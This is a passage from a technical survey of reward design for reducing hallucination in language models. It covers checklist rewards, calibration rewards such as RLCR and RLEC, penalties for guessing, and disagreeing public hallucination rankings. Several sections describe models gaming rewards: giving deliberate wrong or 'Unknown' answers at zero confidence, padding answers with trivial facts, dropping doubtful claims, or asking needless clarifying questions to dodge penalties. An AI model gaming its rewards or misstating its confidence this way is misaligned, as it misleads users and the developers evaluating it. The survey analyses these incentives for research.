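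A poor checklist can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which simple model-written checklists cut GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the better of two answers from 55.6% to 42.9%. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that checklists written by experts tend to be precise but can miss things.

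Applying a finished checklist also takes judgement. Yudong Wang and colleagues used two models to score the same biographies against the same checklists. Qwen had written the biographies before further training, with access to a Wikipedia article. Coverage was 0.82 with Gemini as the judge and 0.36 with GPT-OSS. The gap was much smaller for the trained models, but with a gap as large as this one, a policy would get quite different rewards from the two judges.

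The formulas differ in how they treat true and useful facts that are missing from the list. Suppose the penicillin list omits the fermentation tanks that made mass production possible, and C adds an accurate sentence about them. Plain coverage stays the same. Under the sum of support and coverage, the sentence gains C nothing and might lower its score if the verifier wrongly rejects it. KLCF's truth score gives the sentence some credit. FORK treats it as unnecessary and lowers C's score from 0.89 to 0.86, the same drop a false sentence would cause. FORK's protection against padding therefore depends on a nearly complete list.

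Yudong Wang and colleagues address omissions by merging draft checklists from two companies' models. In a pilot with 75 questions, the merged lists covered the content of answers by several other models. This suggests that merging catches one model's oversights, but it is weaker evidence about facts that all current models tend to omit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their lists are not exhaustive and blame this for the weaker results of a variant that relied more heavily on the checklist.

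Errors on a checklist are worse than omissions. If an item puts Fleming's Nobel Prize in 1944, an answer with the correct year, 1945, loses credit and one that repeats the mistake gains it, so training reinforces the false date. Merging drafts from two models makes omissions rarer but can let in errors from either model. When a question comes with a document, the drafts have to cite evidence from it. For the 2,000 training questions without a document, the instructions tell the models to leave the evidence field empty, and the procedure doesn't check the items against an outside source.

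KLCF has the strongest safeguard, since every item must pass a check against Wikipedia. Li and colleagues concede that a model's knowledge may still be incomplete or wrong, and that using it as the boundary could reinforce mistakes. They reply that training the truth model on verdicts based on Wikipedia helps correct this, and they call the rest a deliberate trade-off, because they want the model to express what it has learned, not to learn new facts. That is reasonable for false items, which the check should mostly remove, but it doesn't help with an important fact that the base model left out of all eight answers. Yuhao Wang and colleagues offer no comparable safeguard for RioRAG, but they warn that automatic extraction may carry over biases from the underlying models, and that its errors are especially risky in high-stakes fields.

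*Rubricon* (2026) presents a method for improving checklists automatically, but still recommends that human experts always review the results. KLCF's 14-billion-parameter model was trained on 13,230 questions. Reviewing one checklist per question, at five minutes each, would take about 1,100 hours. This is expensive, but it only has to be done once, unlike checking every answer during training.

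## Rewards for admitting uncertainty

A reward for coverage gives no credit for leaving out a doubtful fact, so an unsure model scores higher by guessing. Kalai and colleagues argued in September 2025 that most tests of language models create the same incentive. These tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so they end up favouring models that guess.

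In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for *Nature* and added experiments. They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost four times as many errors.

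"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine simply mark each answer right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, has language models rate answers to real users' requests out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could still score 3 or 4, while an answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

The wrong guesses originate in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model whose probabilities fit its training text well will produce errors even if that text contains none. Their proof uses the model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's error rate is at least roughly twice the classifier's. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so the classifier does badly on birthdays that the training text leaves out. If 20% of the birthdays in the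 text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but rewarding accuracy teaches it to answer them.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Some exams discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models and stating the deduction in the question, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would. They call this an open rubric. In one version, a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is

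$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Abstaining earns zero, so answering pays exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$.

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | Expected score at $p$ = 0.6 | At $p$ = 0.8 | At $p$ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds. The *Nature* version has the correct value.

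No single confidence threshold suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. If the question doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, the model has to infer how cautious to be.

To see whether open rubrics would encourage developers to reduce hallucination, they tested four leading models on SimpleQA with and without a consistency check. In the check, the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree. Each cell below gives the average score without the check, then with it.

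| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score under ordinary accuracy scoring, so developers who care about that score have a reason not to use it. With open rubrics, the check raises every model's score. But the gains in the middle column have little to do with admitting uncertainty, because when there was no penalty, Kalai and colleagues changed the check to have the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

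The penalty itself also accounts for more of the effect than telling the model about it. When the question did not mention the penalty of 1, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty raised the score with the check only slightly further, to 0.30, but raised the score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the penalty. They would have done better by refusing every question. Stating the penalty changes a model's behaviour, but not nearly enough to prevent these negative scores.

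### A reward for stated confidence

Kalai and colleagues changed how tests score models but did not train any. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state how confident they are, using a reward they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model answers a question, discusses what might be wrong with its answer, and gives a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

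$$r = c - (q - c)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. A correct answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. At 90% confidence, being right earns 0.99 and being wrong earns −0.81. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

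The last term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating that probability. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. At zero confidence, the reward is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so this is equivalent to abstaining.

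Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

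| Reward | HotpotQA: accuracy (%) | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other datasets: accuracy (%) | Six other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness, with 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1 | 0.31 | 54.0 | 0.35 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

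On HotpotQA, RLCR barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated calibration error. Training for correctness alone made calibration on the other datasets worse than the base model's. A reward of 0.5 for abstaining trained the model only to judge whether its confidence was above or below 50%, so its estimates were less precise.

The fourth row shows why the reward needs both terms. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only the Brier score, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about a benchmark that reports calibration error, where a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would get a perfect score.

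A model can also be calibrated without distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 62% of the time, it can state 62% confidence in every answer. RLCR did better than that, but only modestly. On HotpotQA, a correct answer had a 69% chance of receiving higher confidence than an incorrect one, compared with 50%, or chance, after training for correctness alone.

The method worked less well on obscure facts, which matter most for hallucination. On SimpleQA, the trained model got 12.1% of questions right and had a calibration error of 0.34. Training for correctness alone gave an error of 0.88, so this was a large improvement, but the model's confidence was still a poor guide to whether an answer was true. On TriviaQA, a set of easier factual questions, the error was only 0.06.

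### When a deliberate error pays

The Brier score is one of many scoring rules that make honesty the best policy. Another adds $\ln q$ to the reward for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. These logarithms are never positive, and the penalty for being wrong grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 100%. With one point for correctness, an honest model's expected reward is

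$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is about −0.19. If the model instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and states zero confidence, it earns 0. Deliberately answering wrong is therefore the better choice whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

Damani and colleagues demonstrated this in an artificial task where a model had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution. With the logarithmic reward, the model soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and got 34.4% right. But on HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic reward reached 59.5% accuracy with no sign of deliberate errors, so it was unclear whether the problem mattered outside artificial tasks.

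*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that it does. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards and grouped HotpotQA questions that had missing paragraphs by difficulty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
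| Correctness and Brier score (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and twice the Brier score | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness and 0.19 times the logarithmic score | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |

The logarithmic reward reduced accuracy by two thirds on easy questions and by nine tenths on hard ones, which is consistent with the model giving up where it was least likely to succeed. Some of its answers were simply "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. The same reward cut accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems but did little damage on the full version of HotpotQA. This pattern helps explain why Damani and colleagues saw no problem there.

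Doubling the Brier score also caused harm, so limiting the penalty isn't enough. An honest model's expected reward becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. Tan and colleagues derive a condition for avoiding this. Among rewards that make honesty optimal, a correct answer stated with almost no confidence must earn at least as much as a wrong answer stated with the same confidence. RLCR satisfies the condition exactly, since both earn zero. With the Brier score doubled, the correct answer would earn −1.

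A small weight on the logarithmic score is safe in practice because it violates the condition only when confidence is below about 0.5%. But satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee good training. One reward that Tan and colleagues prove safe still reduced accuracy on the easiest third of another test set, DeepMath-103K, from 53.1% to 33.1%.

### Following a stated threshold

With a confidence estimate, someone else must decide when the model should not answer. In Kalai and colleagues' more direct proposal, the user states a threshold and the model decides whether to answer. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train this behaviour by putting a random threshold in each mathematics question and including the matching penalty in the reward. This failed, as the trained model refused about equally often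 at every threshold, and too often when the threshold was zero.

They then asked the model to state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards. To turn this into a single reward, they averaged the threshold reward over all possible thresholds. The calculation is short if a correct answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention 0, which leaves the rule for answering unchanged. A model with stated confidence $q$ answers whenever $t$ is below $q$, so the averages for a correct and a wrong answer are

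$$\int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = q - \frac{q^2}{2}, \qquad \int_0^q (-t)\,dt = -\frac{q^2}{2}$$

Doubling both gives exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once and gives them all equal weight.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on mathematics. On 100 very hard problems, the model had a 90% chance of giving a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one, compared with 79% after ordinary training for correctness, with no loss of accuracy. They then tested the model on SimpleQA without having trained it on factual questions. Its calibration error was 0.46, down from 0.82 before training and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45. They conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers to subjects the model knows little about.

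The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that the model got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 56% to 70%. But it answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an average error of 0.46 means it was still extremely overconfident. With a cut-off of 50% confidence, it made the right choice between answering and abstaining on 54.0% of questions, whereas always abstaining would have been right on 94.2%.

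*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure of training with stated thresholds to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If six of eight answers are correct and two are wrong, the advantages are +0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for each wrong one, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. The penalty's size can affect the advantages only if a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

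Their method, RLEC, subtracts the mean but does not divide. In the same example, the advantages become +0.5 and −1.5 at a penalty of 1, and +2.5 and −7.5 at a penalty of 9. This restores the difference between thresholds but lets questions with high thresholds dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards for a question by $(1-t)^b$ and raise $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. The penalties start at full strength, when the model has the most to learn about what the thresholds mean, and shrink as training goes on.

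Raising the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased Qwen3-4B's average abstention rate over eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers restored the division, the model again behaved almost identically at every threshold. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLEC did better overall than one trained with RLCR and an external cut-off, although the 4-billion-parameter version did slightly worse. RLEC also allowed finer control, because the RLCR model's confidence scores came only in steps of 0.1.

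Even so, 81% is well short of the 90% that the user asked for, and the shortfall was much greater on obscure facts. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the larger model was right 8.3% of the time when it had to answer. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered was on average 36.8 percentage points below the stated threshold. That is only slightly better than the 37.5-point shortfall it would have had if its accuracy had stayed at 8.3% at every threshold. RLEC made the model abstain more on these questions but barely improved its choice of which ones to abstain on.

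He et al. suggest that errors on such questions often come from missing knowledge, which makes it harder to separate questions the model can answer from those it can't. This is reasonable, but missing knowledge is also the main reason to want a model to abstain. The training data may be partly responsible, since it consisted of mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions that came with paragraphs to read. Binary RAR, which trained on real users' factual questions, did teach Qwen3-8B to decline many trivia questions with little loss of accuracy.

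### From one answer to many claims

All these rewards require a label for whether an answer is true. For free-form answers, a verifier supplies that label, so the model learns to predict the verifier's verdict instead of the truth. Suppose the verifier rejects 15% of true claims because its searches fail. A model trained with RLCR would then maximize its reward by stating 85% confidence in facts it always gets right. At a threshold of 0.9, asserting one of those facts has an expected reward of −0.5, so the model would score higher by abstaining.

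A second difficulty would remain even with a perfect verifier. In a long answer, unlike a short one, the model decides how many claims to make. If the reward adds up a score for each claim, every claim with a probability above the threshold raises the expected total, and trivial claims that are certain to be true raise it most. Under RLCR's reward, even unlikely claims raise the expected total, because a claim whose stated confidence matches its probability $p$ of being correct adds $p^2$ on average. A guess with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.01, and a certain fact adds 1. The model therefore gains by making as many claims as it can.

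The five penicillin answers show the result. The last column assumes the model states full confidence in every true claim and 20% confidence in each of B's four false claims.

| Answer | Sum at $t$ = 0.5 | Sum at $t$ = 0.9 | Average at $t$ = 0.9 | Sum of RLCR rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B: detailed with errors | 12 | −20 | −1.0 | 15.8 |
| C: detailed and clean | 16 | 16 | 1.0 | 16.0 |
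| D: padded | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| E: declines | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The padded answer, D, has the highest sum at every threshold. Raising the threshold increases the penalty for B's errors but doesn't affect D, which has no errors. In a GRPO group with $t = 0.9$, D would have an advantage of about +1.2 and C about +0.9. Averaging per claim removes the length bonus, but then A, C and D tie, and the model can raise its average in the same ways it can raise factual precision.

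In the last column, B scores almost as well as C because the model labels its false claims as doubtful. That may be fair if the reader sees the labels. But few people want a percentage after every sentence, and Kalai and colleagues note that such percentages can sound absurd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." If the interface hides the labels, B misleads the reader as much as it would without them.

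Some researchers have nevertheless trained models to state their confidence in each part of an answer. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and others that attaches a confidence score to every sentence and applies a logarithmic reward. If a sentence has probability $p$ of being true and the model states that probability as its confidence, the sentence earns $p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average, which is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and negative otherwise. Summing these scores would favour short answers, and averaging them would favour answers limited to near-certain claims, so neither gives the model a reason to include a useful fact that it is 90% sure of.

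Wu and colleagues trained a model to give a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution. They knew only whether the final answer was correct, so they used the lowest step confidence as the confidence in the whole solution and rewarded the model for how well it matched the outcome. Multiplying the confidences worked less well for individual steps. In a wrong solution with ten steps, 80% confidence in each multiplies to 11% overall, which looks well calibrated even though the model is overconfident in every step. When the lowest confidence is used, the model has to give the weakest step of a wrong solution a low confidence to score well. The chance that a correct step had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 62% to 79%, with GPT-5 judging which steps were correct.

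This works because a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. A biography has no final answer to check, and an error about the subject's birthplace doesn't make the claims about their publications wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest fitting open-ended answers into their theory by counting an answer as wrong if it contains any falsehood, but they add that it would be natural to count degrees of error. Applying the stricter rule to biographies would bring back the all-or-nothing reward, which favors short answers.

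A checklist can limit how many claims earn credit. Suppose each key fact earns 1, each false claim costs the usual penalty, and other true claims earn nothing. At every threshold, C then scores 8, A and D score 2, and E scores 0. B scores 4 at $t = 0.5$, −4 at 0.75 and −28 at 0.9. A student who plans to check everything could choose the low threshold and rank B second, while a doctor could choose a high one and rank B below a refusal. Filler no longer raises the score, and guessing at a key fact raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The reward would still depend on a good list and an accurate verifier, and it would discourage the model from stating useful facts that the list omits unless it was certain of them.

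*Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, applies calibration to long answers and compares its method with reinforcement learning baselines, including Binary RAR and a three-term reward like Meta's. Those two scored almost the same and, averaged over the three Qwen models, barely improved on the untrained versions, so they are weak baselines. The comparison also uses $F_1@K$, which doesn't penalise filler, so a higher score would not by itself show that a calibrated model had learned to omit filler.

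## Two public hallucination rankings that disagree

Several organisations publish hallucination rates for released models, and a developer might hope to turn one of these measures into a reward. But two public rankings put OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of Anthropic's three 4.5 models, in opposite orders. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models on short factual questions for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested them in longer conversations that required cited sources.

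| Model | AA-Omniscience: correct (%) | AA-Omniscience: hallucination rate (%) | HalluHard: hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 39 | 81 | 64.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 26 | 79.5 |

GPT-5's hallucination rate is three times Haiku's on AA-Omniscience but about 15 points lower than Haiku's on HalluHard. The two groups may have used different reasoning settings, but this probably doesn't explain the reversal, since even without reasoning, GPT-5's rate on HalluHard (71.8%) was lower than Haiku's.

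### A rate that leaves out correct answers

AA-Omniscience began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Each has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke. Models have no search engine or other tools, and their instructions say that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A grading model then labels each response correct ($c$), partially correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) or not attempted ($a$). With these letters standing for the number of responses of each kind, the two main scores are

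$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in the ranking, 57% according to Artificial Analysis. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx, 2026), a blog post, reported its hallucination rate from the benchmark's page as 86%. That rate applies only to the 43 of every 100 questions that GPT-5.5 didn't get right. It answered 37 of those wrong and declined or partly answered the other six. So 37% of all its responses were wrong, and its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was about 20.

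The same post lists rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its conclusion that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much as GLM-5.2 is true only of the questions each model failed to answer correctly. If GLM-5.2 had answered 30% of the questions correctly, for example, it would have been wrong on about 20% of all questions, and GPT-5.5's 37% would be less than twice as high.

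With this denominator, a model's hallucination rate can also rise as it learns. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 40. Its rate is 10 out of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy. Its results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, shows Claude Fable 5.2 with the best net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. These figures imply that about 12% of its responses were wrong, which gives it a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, slightly below that of Gemini 4 Argon.

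Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon's rate on 7 November more precisely as 4.2%, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. Voss treats this as Carbon's hallucination rate on factual questions in general. But the 4.2% is a share of only the responses that were not correct, so if those made up at most 55% of the total, at most 2.3% of all Carbon's responses were wrong.

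Whether Carbon or Fable is more reliable depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable leads on the net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. With a penalty of nine points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 90%, the same responses would give Fable about −29 and Carbon at least 24. Both models might answer differently if the question stated that penalty.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate while knowing very little. At one point, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that its net score of 0 would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

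### Checking claims against the sources a model cites

HalluHard starts with 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, because early mistakes can carry over into later replies. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in models' first replies appeared again later.

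Outside programming, an automatic judge checks five randomly chosen claims from each reply. It searches the web for the cited source and, if necessary, reads the full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but claimed that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers should not change over time.

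In three of HalluHard's four domains, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. In programming, it is the share of replies that contain at least one invented package, import or function call. The overall average therefore combines three percentages of claims with one percentage of replies.

Two postgraduate students checked the judge on more than 120 claims from ten replies. The judge matched their consensus on whether the source supported the claim 87.9% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The test is small and covers only research questions, but the judge did better than SAFE (81.8%), which uses only search snippets.

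The results below, from February 2026, are hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

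### Why the same model can do well on one and badly on the other

Haiku's low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience comes mainly from declining to answer. It got 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, and it declined or partly answered the other 62%. HalluHard gives no credit for declining. A reply without factual claims changes neither the number of hallucinated claims nor the total, so the rate depends only on the claims the model makes. GPT-5 answered more of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, and that greater knowledge probably helped it on HalluHard.

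The form of the question also affects how often models abstain. When Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented subjects, models abstained much more often than in the long conversations. They were more likely to abstain when an artwork or research paper was invented than when it was real but little known. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real item leaves some trace in the training data, which makes models more likely to guess. A model that abstains on short questions may therefore still invent details in a long reply. So GLM-5.2's 28% on AA-Omniscience is a poor guide to how it would perform on HalluHard, where an older model from the same company, GLM-4.7, had a rate of 77.1%.

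Access to search can change the order even within HalluHard. On average, GPT-5.2 hallucinated less than Opus 4.5 without search but more with it. On research questions, search reduced the share of Opus's claims with incorrect references from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2 improved almost as much on references, but 51.6% of its claims still lacked support. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from search results, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias.

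Google's own factuality benchmark shows a similar effect. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and Opus 4.5 scored 30.6%. On the part that allows search, they scored 83.8% and 73.2%. The gap shrank from about 46 points to 11, although differences in the questions may account for some of this.

The choice of questions may matter most. AIGazine, a news site, reports that OpenAI found errors in 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Between 36% and 53% of the same model's claims failed on HalluHard's legal, research and medical questions, even with search. HalluHard's questions are deliberately about obscure material, and its grading also checks whether each citation supports its claim, so both sets of figures could be accurate.

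### What each measure would teach

The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is calculated over a whole set of questions, so it can't score a single answer. The closest per-answer reward would penalize only wrong answers, so a model could maximize it by declining every question.

The net score is a better basis for a reward. It works like Kalai and colleagues' open rubric with a threshold of 0.5, so a model trained on it would learn to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. But the grading rules count a request for more context as not attempting the question, so a model could avoid the penalty for a wrong answer by asking for clarification it doesn't need. And because every question has one short answer, a model can't learn from the score which facts to include in a long answer.

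HalluHard's rate applies directly to long answers. A reward based on it would teach a model to cite real sources and make only claims those sources support, which would make its answers easier to check. But it would also discourage true claims the model can't attribute correctly, and the easiest way to raise the reward would be to drop doubtful claims or add safe ones, as with factual precision.

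Fan and colleagues recognise that a model can lower its error rate by making fewer claims, and argue that checking five random claims from each reply reduces the problem. This makes the comparison between models fairer, since a long reply no longer counts for more than a short one. But the expected error rate among the five claims is the same as in the whole reply, so the incentive to make fewer claims remains.

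Sampling also makes the reward noisy. Suppose the five penicillin answers cited a source for every claim, and the judge made no mistakes. A, C and D would tie, as they do on factual precision. B has four false claims out of twenty, but a random sample of five would miss all four 28% of the time, and B would then score as well as C. This noise matters little over hundreds of replies, but it could mislead training that compares a few answers to one question. E makes no claims, so it has no rate. A developer would have to choose a score for it, and that choice would largely determine how often the model declined to answer.

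### What the laboratories report

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Anthropic also found that hallucination "markedly improved" between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, and that Opus 5 stated an answer confidently while unsure in "a surprising number of cases". These test results don't show which rewards Anthropic used in training.

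Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, show why it helps to report abstentions separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, reports that the model was wrong 12.1% of the time and unsure 55.2% of the time on a difficult multilingual test. If the remaining 32.7% were correct, AA-Omniscience's formula would give it a hallucination rate of 18%. With all three figures, a reader can calculate either rate or apply a different penalty for errors.

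OpenAI's 2025 chart for GPT-5, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, also gave enough information to tell whether a model had lowered its error rate by saying less. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made errors in 4.5% of its claims, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. It averaged 7.2 correct claims per response, compared with 7.7 for o3, so it achieved the lower error rate with little loss of detail.

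OpenAI tests newer models on conversations in which ChatGPT users reported a factual error. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. For example, if a model makes ten claims per response and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 65% of its responses contain an error. With twelve claims and an 8% chance, 63% still do.

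OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead reports whether a response contains any error and whether it repeats the error that a user flagged. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. But neither gives credit for detail, so a model could improve on both by writing less.

OpenAI also gave a hallucination rate for Astra in its launch announcement on 3 September. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the figure was first 4.2%, then 2%, and by the next day 4.2% again. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back, so Astra's advantage briefly grew from about threefold to almost fivefold. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version and test run. For a rate this low, that much variation could halve or double the result. Anka Reuel and Mike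 Hardy, researchers at Stanford, criticised OpenAI for giving almost no details of the test, not even the number of questions. Astra's 4.2% is not comparable with Gemini 4 Carbon's 4.2% on AA-Omniscience because they come from different tests.

OpenAI writes in both cards that reinforcement learning teaches its models to refine their thinking and "recognize their mistakes". It mentions no reward for factual accuracy in either card's training or hallucination section, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI trained Astra against a measure like the ones it reports, or whether the improvement came from greater knowledge, more abstention or something else.

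## Signals taken from the model itself: probes and agreement between samples

Every reward described so far relies on something outside the model being trained, such as a search engine, a checklist or a known answer. Some of the same information may already be inside the model. As a language model writes, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, for each word. The activations behind a false date may differ from those behind a true one, even when both are stated with equal confidence. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise such differences. Reading activations takes very little extra computation, because the model computes them anyway.

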